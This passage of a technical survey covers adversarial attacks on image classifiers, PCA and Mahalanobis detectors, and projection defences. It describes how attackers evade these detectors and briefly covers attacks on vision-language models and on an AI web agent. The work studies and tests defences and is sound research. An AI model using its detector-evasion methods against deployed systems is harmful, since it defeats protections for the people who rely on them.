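Jetley and colleagues then kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen set of directions. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions was often enough to determine the network's decisions, while the flattest directions contributed little. The sets that preserved the most accuracy also contained the largest share of the perturbations found by three attack methods. When they confined an attack to one set at a time, it needed large perturbations if the network could not classify images reduced to that set.

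Part of this agreement is unavoidable, since neither the classifier nor the attacker can use a direction that does not affect the output. But a large leftover weight on an always-black pixel would help only the attacker. If such weights had dominated, the main attack directions would have preserved little accuracy. The test could still miss smaller leftover weights on low-variance directions, which reduce robustness but hardly affect accuracy.

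If a network classifies images using the same directions that attacks exploit, removing some of those directions should reduce accuracy without making the network safe along the rest. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 pixels across to 100 and enlarged them again, which lowered an AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations computed for the original network then changed the label of 41.65% of images instead of all of them. Multiplying the perturbations by ten raised this to 88.30%, although their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm. An attack designed for the resized images was as effective as the original attack had been on the original images.

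### Attacks that leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the second prediction on data with a known manifold. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold consists of all the images these transformations can produce. After attacking a convolutional network, they searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

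They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the span of its 50 nearest neighbours.

The right angle shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that networks are especially sensitive in the directions that lead away from it. Because the transformations have only six degrees of freedom and the images have 784 pixels, even a perturbation in a random direction would have 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the manifold. With 50 neighbours, the figure would be 97%.

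Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the transformation applied to a letter or the code from which a generative model produces an image. They found such examples on every dataset, though these were harder to find. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

As the researchers increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. This fits the idea that a network can learn to classify new images well without becoming less sensitive to changes that never occur among such images.

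### When the predictions compete

A perturbation can leave the manifold and still follow a direction that the classifier uses. For example, adding a faint bar to a C makes it slightly more like a G. No shift or rotation of the C produces that bar, so the change is off the C's manifold. But images across the whole collection vary a lot along this direction, and that variation helps to tell the letters apart. Stutz and colleagues compared perturbations with the changes available to a single image, while Jetley and colleagues looked for directions shared by many images, so their results are compatible.

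The predictions also agree when a low-variance direction contains information about the label, as the offsets between clusters do in Haldar and colleagues' model. They conflict when the steepness off the data subspace comes from weights that training never changed, because those weights don't contribute to accuracy.

The ratio of the two boundary distances determines the direction of the shortest perturbation. If the boundary is $a$ away within the data subspace and $b$ away perpendicular to it, then under the linear approximation a fraction $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of the perturbation's squared length lies outside the subspace.

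| $a/b$ | Share of squared length off the subspace | Length if confined to the subspace, relative to the shortest | Length if confined off the subspace, relative to the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 96% | 5.1 | 1.02 |

Smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay increase $b$, which moves a network toward the first row of the table. Blocking only the directions off the subspace helps networks in the last row greatly but those in the first row hardly at all.

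The result also depends on how the attacker measures size. Suppose images vary only in 50 of their 784 pixels. The gradient has length 1 on those 50 pixels and length 0.5 on the other 734, spread evenly within each group, and the output is 1. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the distances to the boundary are:

| Pixels changed | Euclidean norm | Sup norm |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that vary | 1 | 0.14 |
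| The 734 that are constant | 2 | 0.07 |

The shortest Euclidean perturbation has 80% of its squared length on the pixels that vary. A sup-norm attack changes every pixel by the same amount, so it has 94% of its squared length on the constant pixels. The same network can therefore support either prediction, depending on the norm. Haldar and colleagues' bounds show a similar contrast between the norms.

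### Why a smaller search space saves queries

An attacker with full access to a network can compute its gradient, but one who sees only the predicted label has to estimate the gradient's direction from many trial images. Each label shows only which side of the decision boundary a trial image is on. *GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) analyses this problem for boundaries that are nearly flat close to the data. The main term in its error bound scales as $\sqrt{m/N}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions searched and $N$ is the number of queries.

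For normally distributed trial points around a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is approximately

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \pi m/(2N)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the true direction's length that lies in the searched subspace. A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate. The table gives the values after 1,000 queries about a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with assumed values of $\rho$ in the last two rows.

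| Directions searched | $m$ | $\rho$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 1 | 0.065 |
| A random subspace | 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| A subspace that holds most of the gradient | 9,408 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| One direction taken from a similar network | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Searching a random subspace doesn't reduce the number of queries needed, because the part of the gradient it misses cancels the benefit of searching fewer dimensions. However, searching a subspace with $\rho = 0.8$ works as well with 1,000 queries as searching the whole space with about 10,000. This reduction depends on knowing in advance where the network is sensitive.

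Low frequencies were the usual choice because the decision boundaries of networks trained on photographs tend to be closest in those directions. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether the benefit came from low frequencies or from having fewer dimensions. They compared attacks confined to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using the same number of frequencies each time, on ImageNet classifiers and the leading defences from a 2017 competition. Low frequencies always did best. Sharma and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded after a fixed number of steps and how well they transferred between networks, but did not count queries.

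Low-frequency attacks outperformed unrestricted ones only against defended networks. They did worse against an ordinary network whose gradient was known, as expected, because the restriction only removes options. The defended networks had undergone adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary away mainly at high frequencies and so leaves the network relatively vulnerable at low ones. The competition's winning defence added a denoising step to such a network, but this step gave no extra protection against low-frequency attacks. People could see these perturbations at the competition's sup-norm limit of 16/255.

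Some recent attacks still use a fixed low-frequency subspace. *GSBA^K* (2025) searches 9,408 dimensions, or 6.25% of the frequency components of a 224 by 224 image. Others use information about the particular image or a similar network. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combined directions from substitute networks with random ones and needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) used the edges in an image of the target class and reported needing over 70% fewer queries than the best existing attacks. The advantage held only for small numbers of queries, after which progress levelled off.

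*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses frequency information to choose a starting direction without making any queries. It proves that, on average, this direction agrees with the signs of the true gradient better than chance, and that the number of queries the search needs depends on its dimension. Besides shrinking the search space, attacks can save queries by using momentum from earlier steps to anticipate the next direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) outperformed 13 methods this way in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

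### Vision transformers and vision-language models

No published study appears to have measured boundary distances along high- and low-variance pixel directions in vision transformers or vision-language models. The closest evidence on inputs comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who studied a CLIP model with a vision transformer image encoder. When they restricted its inputs to 32 by 32 pixels, the images it confidently matched to "a photo of a cat" had a participation ratio of 2,650 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 for real cat photographs. But they generated the matched images from noise, so the result does not show the direction of the shortest perturbation of a photograph.

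Other studies have examined embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent its inputs internally. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder and compared the embeddings of clean and attacked photographs. The attacked embeddings had more of their energy in the directions along which clean embeddings vary least, and were harder to reconstruct from the top ten principal components of the clean ones. But the two distributions differed most along the top 20 or so components, so the attacks had also changed the embeddings substantially along high-variance directions.

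Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' theory explains only part of this. In it, an attack multiplies each component of an embedding by $\lambda/(\sigma+\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is the variance along that component and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. This factor is always below 1, so every component shrinks, and the low-variance components make up a larger share of the embedding only because they shrink less. The movement away from clean embeddings also seems partly avoidable. When attackers of CLIP accounted for a detector based on distance to clean embeddings, its score fell from above 99% to between 60% and 74%, where 50% is chance.

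*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) shows that pixel changes of less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move an embedding a long way along high-variance directions. The researchers started from AI-generated images and searched for perturbations that would raise or lower one leading principal coordinate. The altered images still looked much the same to a person. Because the search targeted those coordinates, the result does not show that ordinary attacks tend to move embeddings along them.

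In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied directions defined by a model's weights. They attacked three models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, by changing pixels by at most 0.005. In some layers outside the attention mechanism, the attacks turned the internal representations towards the directions that the next set of weights transmits most weakly. Attention layers did not show this pattern. Deliberately strengthening the effect made the models' image descriptions worse, though much less so for Gemma 3 than for the other two.

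This attack keeps information about the image from reaching later layers instead of pushing an output across a boundary. Its use of weakly transmitted directions therefore does not contradict the rule that a linear classifier's shortest perturbations follow its largest weights. A weakly transmitted direction also need not have low variance in the data, so the result does not test either prediction.

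### Language-model embeddings

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) shifted these vectors slightly to steer models towards harmless answers. Each shifted vector remained closer to its own token's original vector than to any other token's, yet the output changed significantly. In one sense, any such shift produces a vector outside the data, because the model normally receives only the exact token vectors. But about 100,000 token vectors in a space of 1,152 or more dimensions probably vary along every direction, so the theorems about unused directions would not apply.

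*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares how strongly two models that turn sentences into embeddings respond to small, continuous changes in the mixture of tokens they receive. It chooses the directions of these changes at random for each sentence and does not rank them by the variance of the data. No one appears to have published a direct test, which would measure how far token vectors have to move along their high- and low-variance principal components before a model's answer changes.

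## Detecting adversarial images from low-variance principal components

Even a small perturbation can put an image unusually far out along the low-variance principal components of its dataset. Several detectors flag adversarial images by checking for this. They work well against attackers who do not know about the detector, but much worse against those who do.

### The whitening detector

Hendrycks and his co-author Kevin Gimpel introduced a simple detector of this kind in 2016. It works in four steps:

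1. Compute the mean $\bar x$ of the clean training images, their principal components $v_j$ and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each component.
2. Whiten the test image $x$, which gives the coefficients $c_j = v_j \cdot (x - \bar x)/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$.
3. Take the coefficients of the lowest-variance components and compute their variance.
4. Flag the image as adversarial if this number exceeds a threshold.

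For clean images, the expected square of every coefficient is 1, whatever the variance of its component. If an attack moves the image by $\delta$ along $v_j$, independently of where the image lay before, the expected square rises to $1 + \delta^2/\lambda_j$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this gives:

| Variance of the component | Expected squared coefficient after the attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
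| 0.001 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 1,001 |

The same change is invisible along the first component and obvious along the last.

A single coefficient can be large by chance, so the detector pools many of them, using the last 573 on CIFAR-10. If these were independent and normally distributed, their variance would differ between clean images by only about 6%, and an attack that raised it by 20% would stand out. The variance differs more between real photographs, because a picture of grass contains more fine detail than a picture of the sky.

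Hendrycks and Gimpel tested two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, here 10/255 of the pixel range. The iterative attack takes many steps of 1/255. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one (50% for random guessing).

| Dataset | Coefficients used | FGSM | Iterative attack |
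|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 700th to last (784th) | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to last (3,072nd) | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 10,000th to last | 100% | 92.4% |

On all three datasets, every FGSM image had a score more than ten standard deviations from the clean average. On MNIST, the gap was more than 10 billion standard deviations.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty to the iterative attack, meant to keep the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. The attack then failed for every MNIST digit and for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. But this was a weak test. If clean scores are normally distributed, about a third of clean images lie outside the permitted range before the attack begins. The penalty also used a logarithm that is undefined outside that range, so a single step out of it could make the search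 fail. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely, and suggested combining several detectors.

### The black border of MNIST

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined this detector and nine others using a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean distance, that produces a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, they confirmed that attacked and clean images are similar along the leading components but differ greatly along the last ones.

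They traced the difference to the black border of the images. The last components consist mostly of border pixels, which attacks brighten slightly. The last 74 components hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set.

This explains the figure of 10 billion standard deviations. The total variance of MNIST is about 50, so a component with a fraction $10^{-30}$ of that variance has a standard deviation of about $7 \times 10^{-15}$. Brightening a border pixel by 10/255 can move the image more than a trillion standard deviations along such a component. Variances this small are rounding errors, like those that whitening magnified in Tanay and Griffin's experiment. Of the 85 coefficients that the detector uses on MNIST, 74 belong to these components, so its score depends mainly on whether the border is still black.

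At this scale, even a change of one millionth of the pixel range would trigger the detector but would hardly affect the network's output. The result therefore shows little about how much the network relies on the border.

On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images, and they concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 100% for FGSM on CIFAR-10, but their perturbations were much larger. Changing all 3,072 values by 10/255 gives a Euclidean length of 2.17, while Carlini and Wagner's attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.169. The effect on the coefficients depends on the squared length, which was about 165 times smaller for Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The detector can therefore catch attacks on photographs that use large perturbations but miss those that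 succeed with small ones.

### Attacks confined to the leading components

An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it. Carlini and Wagner restricted their perturbations to the leading components, leaving every later component unchanged, and still produced adversarial images that the detector did not flag. If a perturbation doesn't change the components the detector inspects, the adversarial image gets exactly the same score as the clean one, so no threshold can separate them.

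This restriction lengthens the adversarial perturbation more when more of the network's sensitivity lies in the inspected components. If they contain a fraction $s$ of the squared length of the input gradient, then under the linear approximation the shortest perturbation that avoids them is $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ times as long as the shortest one overall. For a gradient spread evenly over all components, avoiding the last 573 on CIFAR-10 makes the perturbation 11% longer, and avoiding the last 85 on MNIST makes it 6% longer. Evasion would require a much longer perturbation only if the network responded mainly to the inspected components, for example 3.2 times as long with $s = 0.9$.

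Melamed and colleagues' theorems and Shamir and colleagues' off-manifold attacks show that sensitivity along low-variance directions can be sufficient for an attack. Carlini and Wagner's confined attacks show that it is not necessary, since a network can be vulnerable without it. An unusual score along the last components is a side effect of how common attacks choose their perturbations, and an attacker can remove it.

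### Adding noise to the last components

Later detectors used low-variance components in other ways. Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, started from the observation that many attacks stop just after crossing the decision boundary. Their detector makes several copies of a test image, adds random noise to each copy along the last 500 to 1,500 principal components, and classifies the copies. If any copy gets a different label from the original, the detector raises an alarm. With noise on the last 1,000 components of CIFAR-10 images, the results were:

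| Copies per image | False alarms | FGSM detected | PGD detected | L-BFGS detected | Carlini–Wagner detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50% | 55% | 89% | 96% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 75% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

The two attacks on the right look for short perturbations and tend to stop close to the boundary, which makes them easy to detect. FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget and can carry an image well past the boundary.

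In a linear approximation, the chance of an alarm depends strongly on how far the image lies beyond the boundary. Suppose the noise moves an image toward or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the image lies 0.05 beyond the boundary, each noisy copy has a 31% chance of crossing back, and ten copies give a 98% chance of an alarm. If it lies 0.3 beyond, ten copies raise an alarm only about 1% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector could therefore try a somewhat larger perturbation that moves the image farther into the wrong class. Yadav and colleagues did not test this; their attackers had full knowledge of the classifier but did not target the detector.

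An adaptive version measures how much the class probabilities change and stops as soon as the evidence is clear. On a set of half clean and half attacked images, it needed about two copies per image instead of 13 to 16. It detected 84% to 98% of attacks, depending on the method, with about 5% false alarms.

The detector also provides indirect evidence that this CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to the lowest-variance directions of its input, because noise confined to the last components can change a label only if the network responds to them.

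### Components of a single image

Finding the principal components of a whole dataset takes a lot of computation when the images are large. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) instead computed them separately for each ImageNet photograph. They treated each of the image's 224 rows of pixels as a data point, which gives up to 224 components describing how the rows differ.

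The detector removes an image's principal components one at a time, starting with the one with the lowest variance, and classifies what is left. It records the number of components at which the network's top prediction changes, along with a probability from the network. A simple classifier then uses these two numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

Jere and colleagues tested three networks and three attacks. The detector was right 94.81% of the time on the network and attack it had learned from, and 93.36% on average across other combinations. The samples were small, with 128 clean images and 100 adversarial ones per combination, and included only clean images that the network had classified correctly. Attackers had full access to the network but did not try to evade the detector.

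These components also differ from the low-variance directions of the dataset, because a component that is small in one photograph may be large in another. The results suggest that adversarial predictions depend on different parts of an image than correct ones do, but they do not show that the attacks changed images along directions in which ImageNet photographs rarely vary.

### Detection without examples of attacks

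Many detectors learn from examples of particular attacks and may fail on others. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein et al., 2022) describes a detector trained only on clean images. It combines an image's coordinates along the dataset's 32 lowest-variance principal components with 13 measures of how sharply the network's loss curves around the image and around the network's internal representations of it. The detector flags images for which this combination of 45 numbers is unusual.

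On CIFAR-10, the 32 highest-variance components gave an average AUROC of 50% against eight attacks, which is no better than chance. The low-variance components alone gave 88.5%, the curvature measures alone 86.0%, and the two together 94.9%. The full detector reached 89.7% on CIFAR-100 and 94.6% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Cheng and colleagues also compared FGSM with random noise of the same size. FGSM increased the variance along the last component by much more and came closer to the theoretical maximum, which an attack reaches only if its whole perturbation lies along that component. This comparison is better evidence than a high detection score that an attack favours a low-variance direction, because even evenly spread noise can produce a high score.

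The results varied with the size of the perturbation. For sup-norm attacks of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was at least 99.9%. For DeepFool's short Euclidean perturbations, it was 84.6%. The detector scored 98.9% against AutoAttack, and Cheng and colleagues speculated that AutoAttack leaves more traces because it combines several attacks. A simpler explanation is that they allowed AutoAttack sup-norm perturbations of up to 0.3, almost ten times the limit for the other sup-norm attacks.

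None of the eight attacks took the detector into account. If the gradient were spread evenly across all 3,072 components, an attacker who avoided 32 of them would need a perturbation only 0.5% longer. The attacker would still have to evade the curvature measures, which would probably provide most of any remaining protection.

### Mahalanobis distance in feature space

The same idea can be applied to the features inside a network instead of to pixels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the vector $f(x)$ that a network computes just before its final layer. They calculated the mean $\mu_c$ of this vector for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the variation within classes. The score of an image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

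$$\min_c \; (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

In terms of the principal components of $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared whitened coefficients, $\sum_j y_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $y_j$ is the position of $f(x) - \mu_c$ along component $j$. The distance includes all the coefficients, while the whitening detector uses only the last ones. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ makes both methods very sensitive to unusual movement along low-variance components.

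Lee and colleagues' full method combines scores from several layers, using weights learned from examples of attacks. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 99.9% against FGSM, 91.6% against DeepFool and 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. When the detector was trained only on FGSM examples, its AUROC fell to 78.1% against DeepFool but was still 93.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

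Lee and colleagues derived the score from a model of how the network classifies images, which suggests that it measures confidence in the predicted class. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, showed that most of its power to detect anomalies comes from something other than this confidence. They split the 512 feature components of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into the first nine, which hold about 70% of the variance, and the rest, then measured how well each group classified CIFAR-10 images and distinguished them from house-number photographs.

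| Feature components | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| 10th to 512th | 20.5% | 94.05% |

Nine components are enough for classification because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions around their common average. The other 503 components are almost useless for classification but detect unfamiliar images slightly better than the full set. Detection did not require the class means, since a version that measured the distance to the overall mean of the features also reached 93.92%.

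The results for adversarial attacks were similar to those for house numbers. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the version without class means, which used only the components from the tenth on, had an AUROC of 90.9% against DeepFool, compared with 91.4% for the original method. The class means mattered more on CIFAR-100, where the same change reduced the AUROC against DeepFool from 85.3% to 73.5%.

Low variance in feature space does not imply low variance in pixel space, because a network can turn a change along a high-variance pixel direction into an unusual combination of features. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results therefore show where attacks can be detected inside a network, but not which input directions the attacks use.

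Inspecting features instead of pixels does not guarantee better detection. Carlini and Wagner tested an earlier detector by Xin Li and Fuxin Li that used principal components of a network's convolutional layers. Its first stage caught only 56% of their attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images, even though the attacks were not designed to evade it.

### Attackers who know about the detector

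A Mahalanobis score is a smooth function of the image, so an attacker can lower it by gradient descent while also controlling the network's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to an image that leave the network's answer the same, the reverse of the usual problem. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector caught 100% of these images when the attack's objective did not include the Mahalanobis distance and 0% when it did. A second detector, fitted to data the attacker had not used, also caught none of the images in the second group. Evading detection did not require larger perturbations or reduce the attack's success. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of about 12, far longer than in ordinary attacks, so these detection rates do not directly apply to small perturbations.

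*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that Mahalanobis detection worked well against typical attacks on radiology networks, though with more false alarms than the paper's own noise-based method. The paper reports the same weakness, describing Mahalanobis detection as still vulnerable to attackers who adapt to the features it uses.

Detectors that work directly on pixels have a similar problem. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training data and measures how sharply brightness changes across an image, which is closely related to the image's high-frequency content. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can bring this measure close to its normal value, but the attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger perturbation. PGD raised the measure less than FGSM did and fooled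 the network more often, although neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

Training a detector against attackers who know about it helps, but only partly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network on images designed to fool both it and the original classifier. Their detector flags an image if the second network gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. Under direct sup-norm attacks, it did substantially better than a simplified Mahalanobis detector and three other methods. Even so, more than half of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the detector, which wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images:

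| Dataset | PGD, sup-norm limit 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner-style attack, Euclidean limit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only against sup-norm attacks, which may explain why it failed against Euclidean ones on the first two datasets. Which attack could make larger changes, measured by Euclidean length, also depended on image size. On the small images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a sup-norm limit of 8/255 allows a length of at most 1.74, less than the Euclidean attack was allowed. On STL-10 photographs at their standard size of 96 by 96 pixels, the sup-norm limit allows a length of up to 5.2, which is more than the Euclidean attack was allowed.

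## Projecting inputs onto the high-variance directions

Detectors inspect the low-variance components of an image for signs of an attack. A simpler defence is to discard those components before classifying the image. This makes the classifier completely insensitive to the discarded directions but leaves it sensitive to the others.

### What projection removes and what it leaves

Let the columns of $V$ be the top $k$ principal components, and let $P = VV^\top$. For data with mean zero, the defence replaces each input $x$ with its projection $Px$. If a perturbation $\delta$ is perpendicular to all $k$ components, then $P\delta = 0$ and $P(x + \delta) = Px$, so any classifier, including a deep network, receives the same input however large $\delta$ is. By contrast, smaller initial weights and weight decay only move the decision boundary farther away in the perpendicular directions.

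For a linear classifier, $w \cdot Px = (Pw) \cdot x$, so the projection in effect replaces the weights $w$ with $Pw$. The boundary distance becomes

$$\frac{|w \cdot Px|}{\|Pw\|_2}$$

For an input that already lies in the kept subspace, this distance equals the distance to the original boundary measured within that subspace. Projection increases the distance to the boundary in the full input space by a factor of $\|w\|_2/\|Pw\|_2$, which is large only if most of $w$ lay outside the subspace.

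Suppose the projection keeps one coordinate and discards a border pixel that is always zero. Both classifiers below output 3 on one class and −3 on the other.

| Classes on the kept coordinate | Weight on the kept coordinate | Weight on the border pixel | Distance before projection | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 3 | −30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

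Both classifiers are equally fragile before projection. Projection makes the first ten times more robust but does not improve the robustness of the second, whose classes are close together along the coordinate needed to separate them.

Projection never lengthens a weight vector, so it cannot reduce the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary for inputs in the kept subspace. It can reduce the sup-norm distance, which depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose all training inputs are multiples of $(2, 1)$ and the weights are $(1, 0)$. Projection changes the weights to $(0.8, 0.4)$, which raises the sum from 1 to 1.2. For the input $(2, 1)$, the Euclidean distance rises from 2 to 2.24, but the sup-norm distance falls from 2 to 1.67 because an attacker can now also change the output through the second pixel.

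### Tests on digits and motion sensors

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, projected the training data, trained a new classifier on the result, and projected every test input the same way. They found that a linear SVM trained on unprojected MNIST images put large weights on many of the components with the least variance, and that this pattern mostly disappeared after projection and retraining.

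They attacked SVMs and a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The robust accuracies below are calculated from their attack success rates, which count only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

| Data and classifier | Attack | Attacker knows of the projection | Components kept | Clean accuracy, without and with projection | Robust accuracy, without and with projection |
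|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM | Optimal, Euclidean length 0.5 | Yes | 80 of 784 | 91.5%, 90.6% | 1%, 73% |
| MNIST, SVM | Optimal for the original SVM, Euclidean length 0.5 | No | 80 of 784 | 91.5%, 90.6% | 1%, 89% |
| MNIST, network | One gradient step, Euclidean length 1 | Yes | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | 57%, 81% |
| MNIST, network | FGSM, sup-norm limit 0.05 | Yes | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | 57%, 87% |
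| MNIST, network | Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean length 1 | Yes | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | 34%, 68% |
| Phone motion sensors, SVM | Optimal, Euclidean length 0.5 | Yes | 70 of 561 | 96.7%, 94.4% | 22%, 49% |

The gains were limited. The perturbation length at which the MNIST SVM misclassified half the test images rose from 0.16 to 0.95. For the network, the length at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 90% of the time rose only from 1.5 to 2.16.

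Bhagoji and colleagues also tested a gradual version, anti-whitening, which multiplies each component by a power of its standard deviation instead of deleting the lowest-variance ones. This is the opposite of the whitening that made Tanay and Griffin's SVMs so fragile. With a power of 2, an SVM's regularization penalty for a weight on a component with variance 0.01 is 10,000 times the penalty for the same weight on a component with variance 1. Against the one-step Euclidean attack, anti-whitening protected the network about as well as keeping only 40 components did, and clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.3%.

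### Why other tests found little gain

Bhagoji and colleagues found that projection helped a convolutional network only marginally, and suggested that it removes local information that such networks use. Carlini and Wagner retested the defence with 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust kept 25 and withstood perturbations nearly three times as large as the network that kept all 784 did. Yet it was easier to attack than almost any unprotected convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner also turned the projected digits back into images and trained a convolutional network on them. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

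Convolutional filters share their weights across the image, so they have no untrained border weights for projection to remove. That may be why the fully connected networks gained more. Alternatively, retraining may have made the convolutional network more sensitive to the directions that projection kept. Measuring the distance from inputs to the network's decision boundary inside and outside the kept subspace, before and after retraining, would distinguish these explanations.

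Haldar and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that principal-component projection does not improve robustness in practice, but both papers report mixed results. In *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, Alemany and Pissinou (2020) trained a recurrent network to recognize 12 physical activities from 22 body-sensor readings. They retrained it on 6, 11 or 18 principal components and tested it with a sup-norm attack designed with full knowledge of the network. At an attack limit of 0.8, robustness was 24% higher with 11 components than without projection, but 44% lower with 18 and 61% lower with 6.

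Alemany and Pissinou attribute the success with 11 components to the data's intrinsic dimension, which they put at 9 to 11. But on their other measure, the attack limit at which 30% of attacks succeeded, 11 components did worse than no projection (0.40 versus 0.51), while 18 components did better (0.76). The experiment shows that projection can reduce robustness, but gives little guidance on how many components to keep.

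In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) tested a different defence, based on Jere and colleagues' detector, which removes a single photograph's own components until the predicted label changes. Gupte and colleagues used the new label as the corrected answer, without retraining the classifier. On a ResNet-18, this recovered the right label for every image altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, but for only 28% of images altered by FGSM with a limit of 0.03 and 1.6% with a limit of 0.5.

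The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so the correct class is usually still the network's second choice. Just switching to the second choice recovered 96.4% of the labels. The perfect score is therefore due more to how that attack works than to the use of principal components. None of the attackers knew of the defence, and Gupte and colleagues suspected that one who did could bypass it.

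Part of the disagreement comes from how much the attacker knows about the defense. An attacker unaware of a projection wastes effort on components the projection discards, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues' SVM scored 89% against such an attacker and 73% against an informed one. The difference was larger for JPEG compression, which mostly discards fine detail. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent had to read. Accuracy was 40% under attacks that ignored the compression and 8% under attacks that accounted for it.

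Retraining matters because a network trained on complete images may fail on projected ones even without an attack, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' DenseNet-121 did on low-pass images. But retraining cannot explain why Bhagoji and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner, and Alemany and Pissinou disagree, since they all retrained their networks. Their results vary more with the architecture and the number of components.

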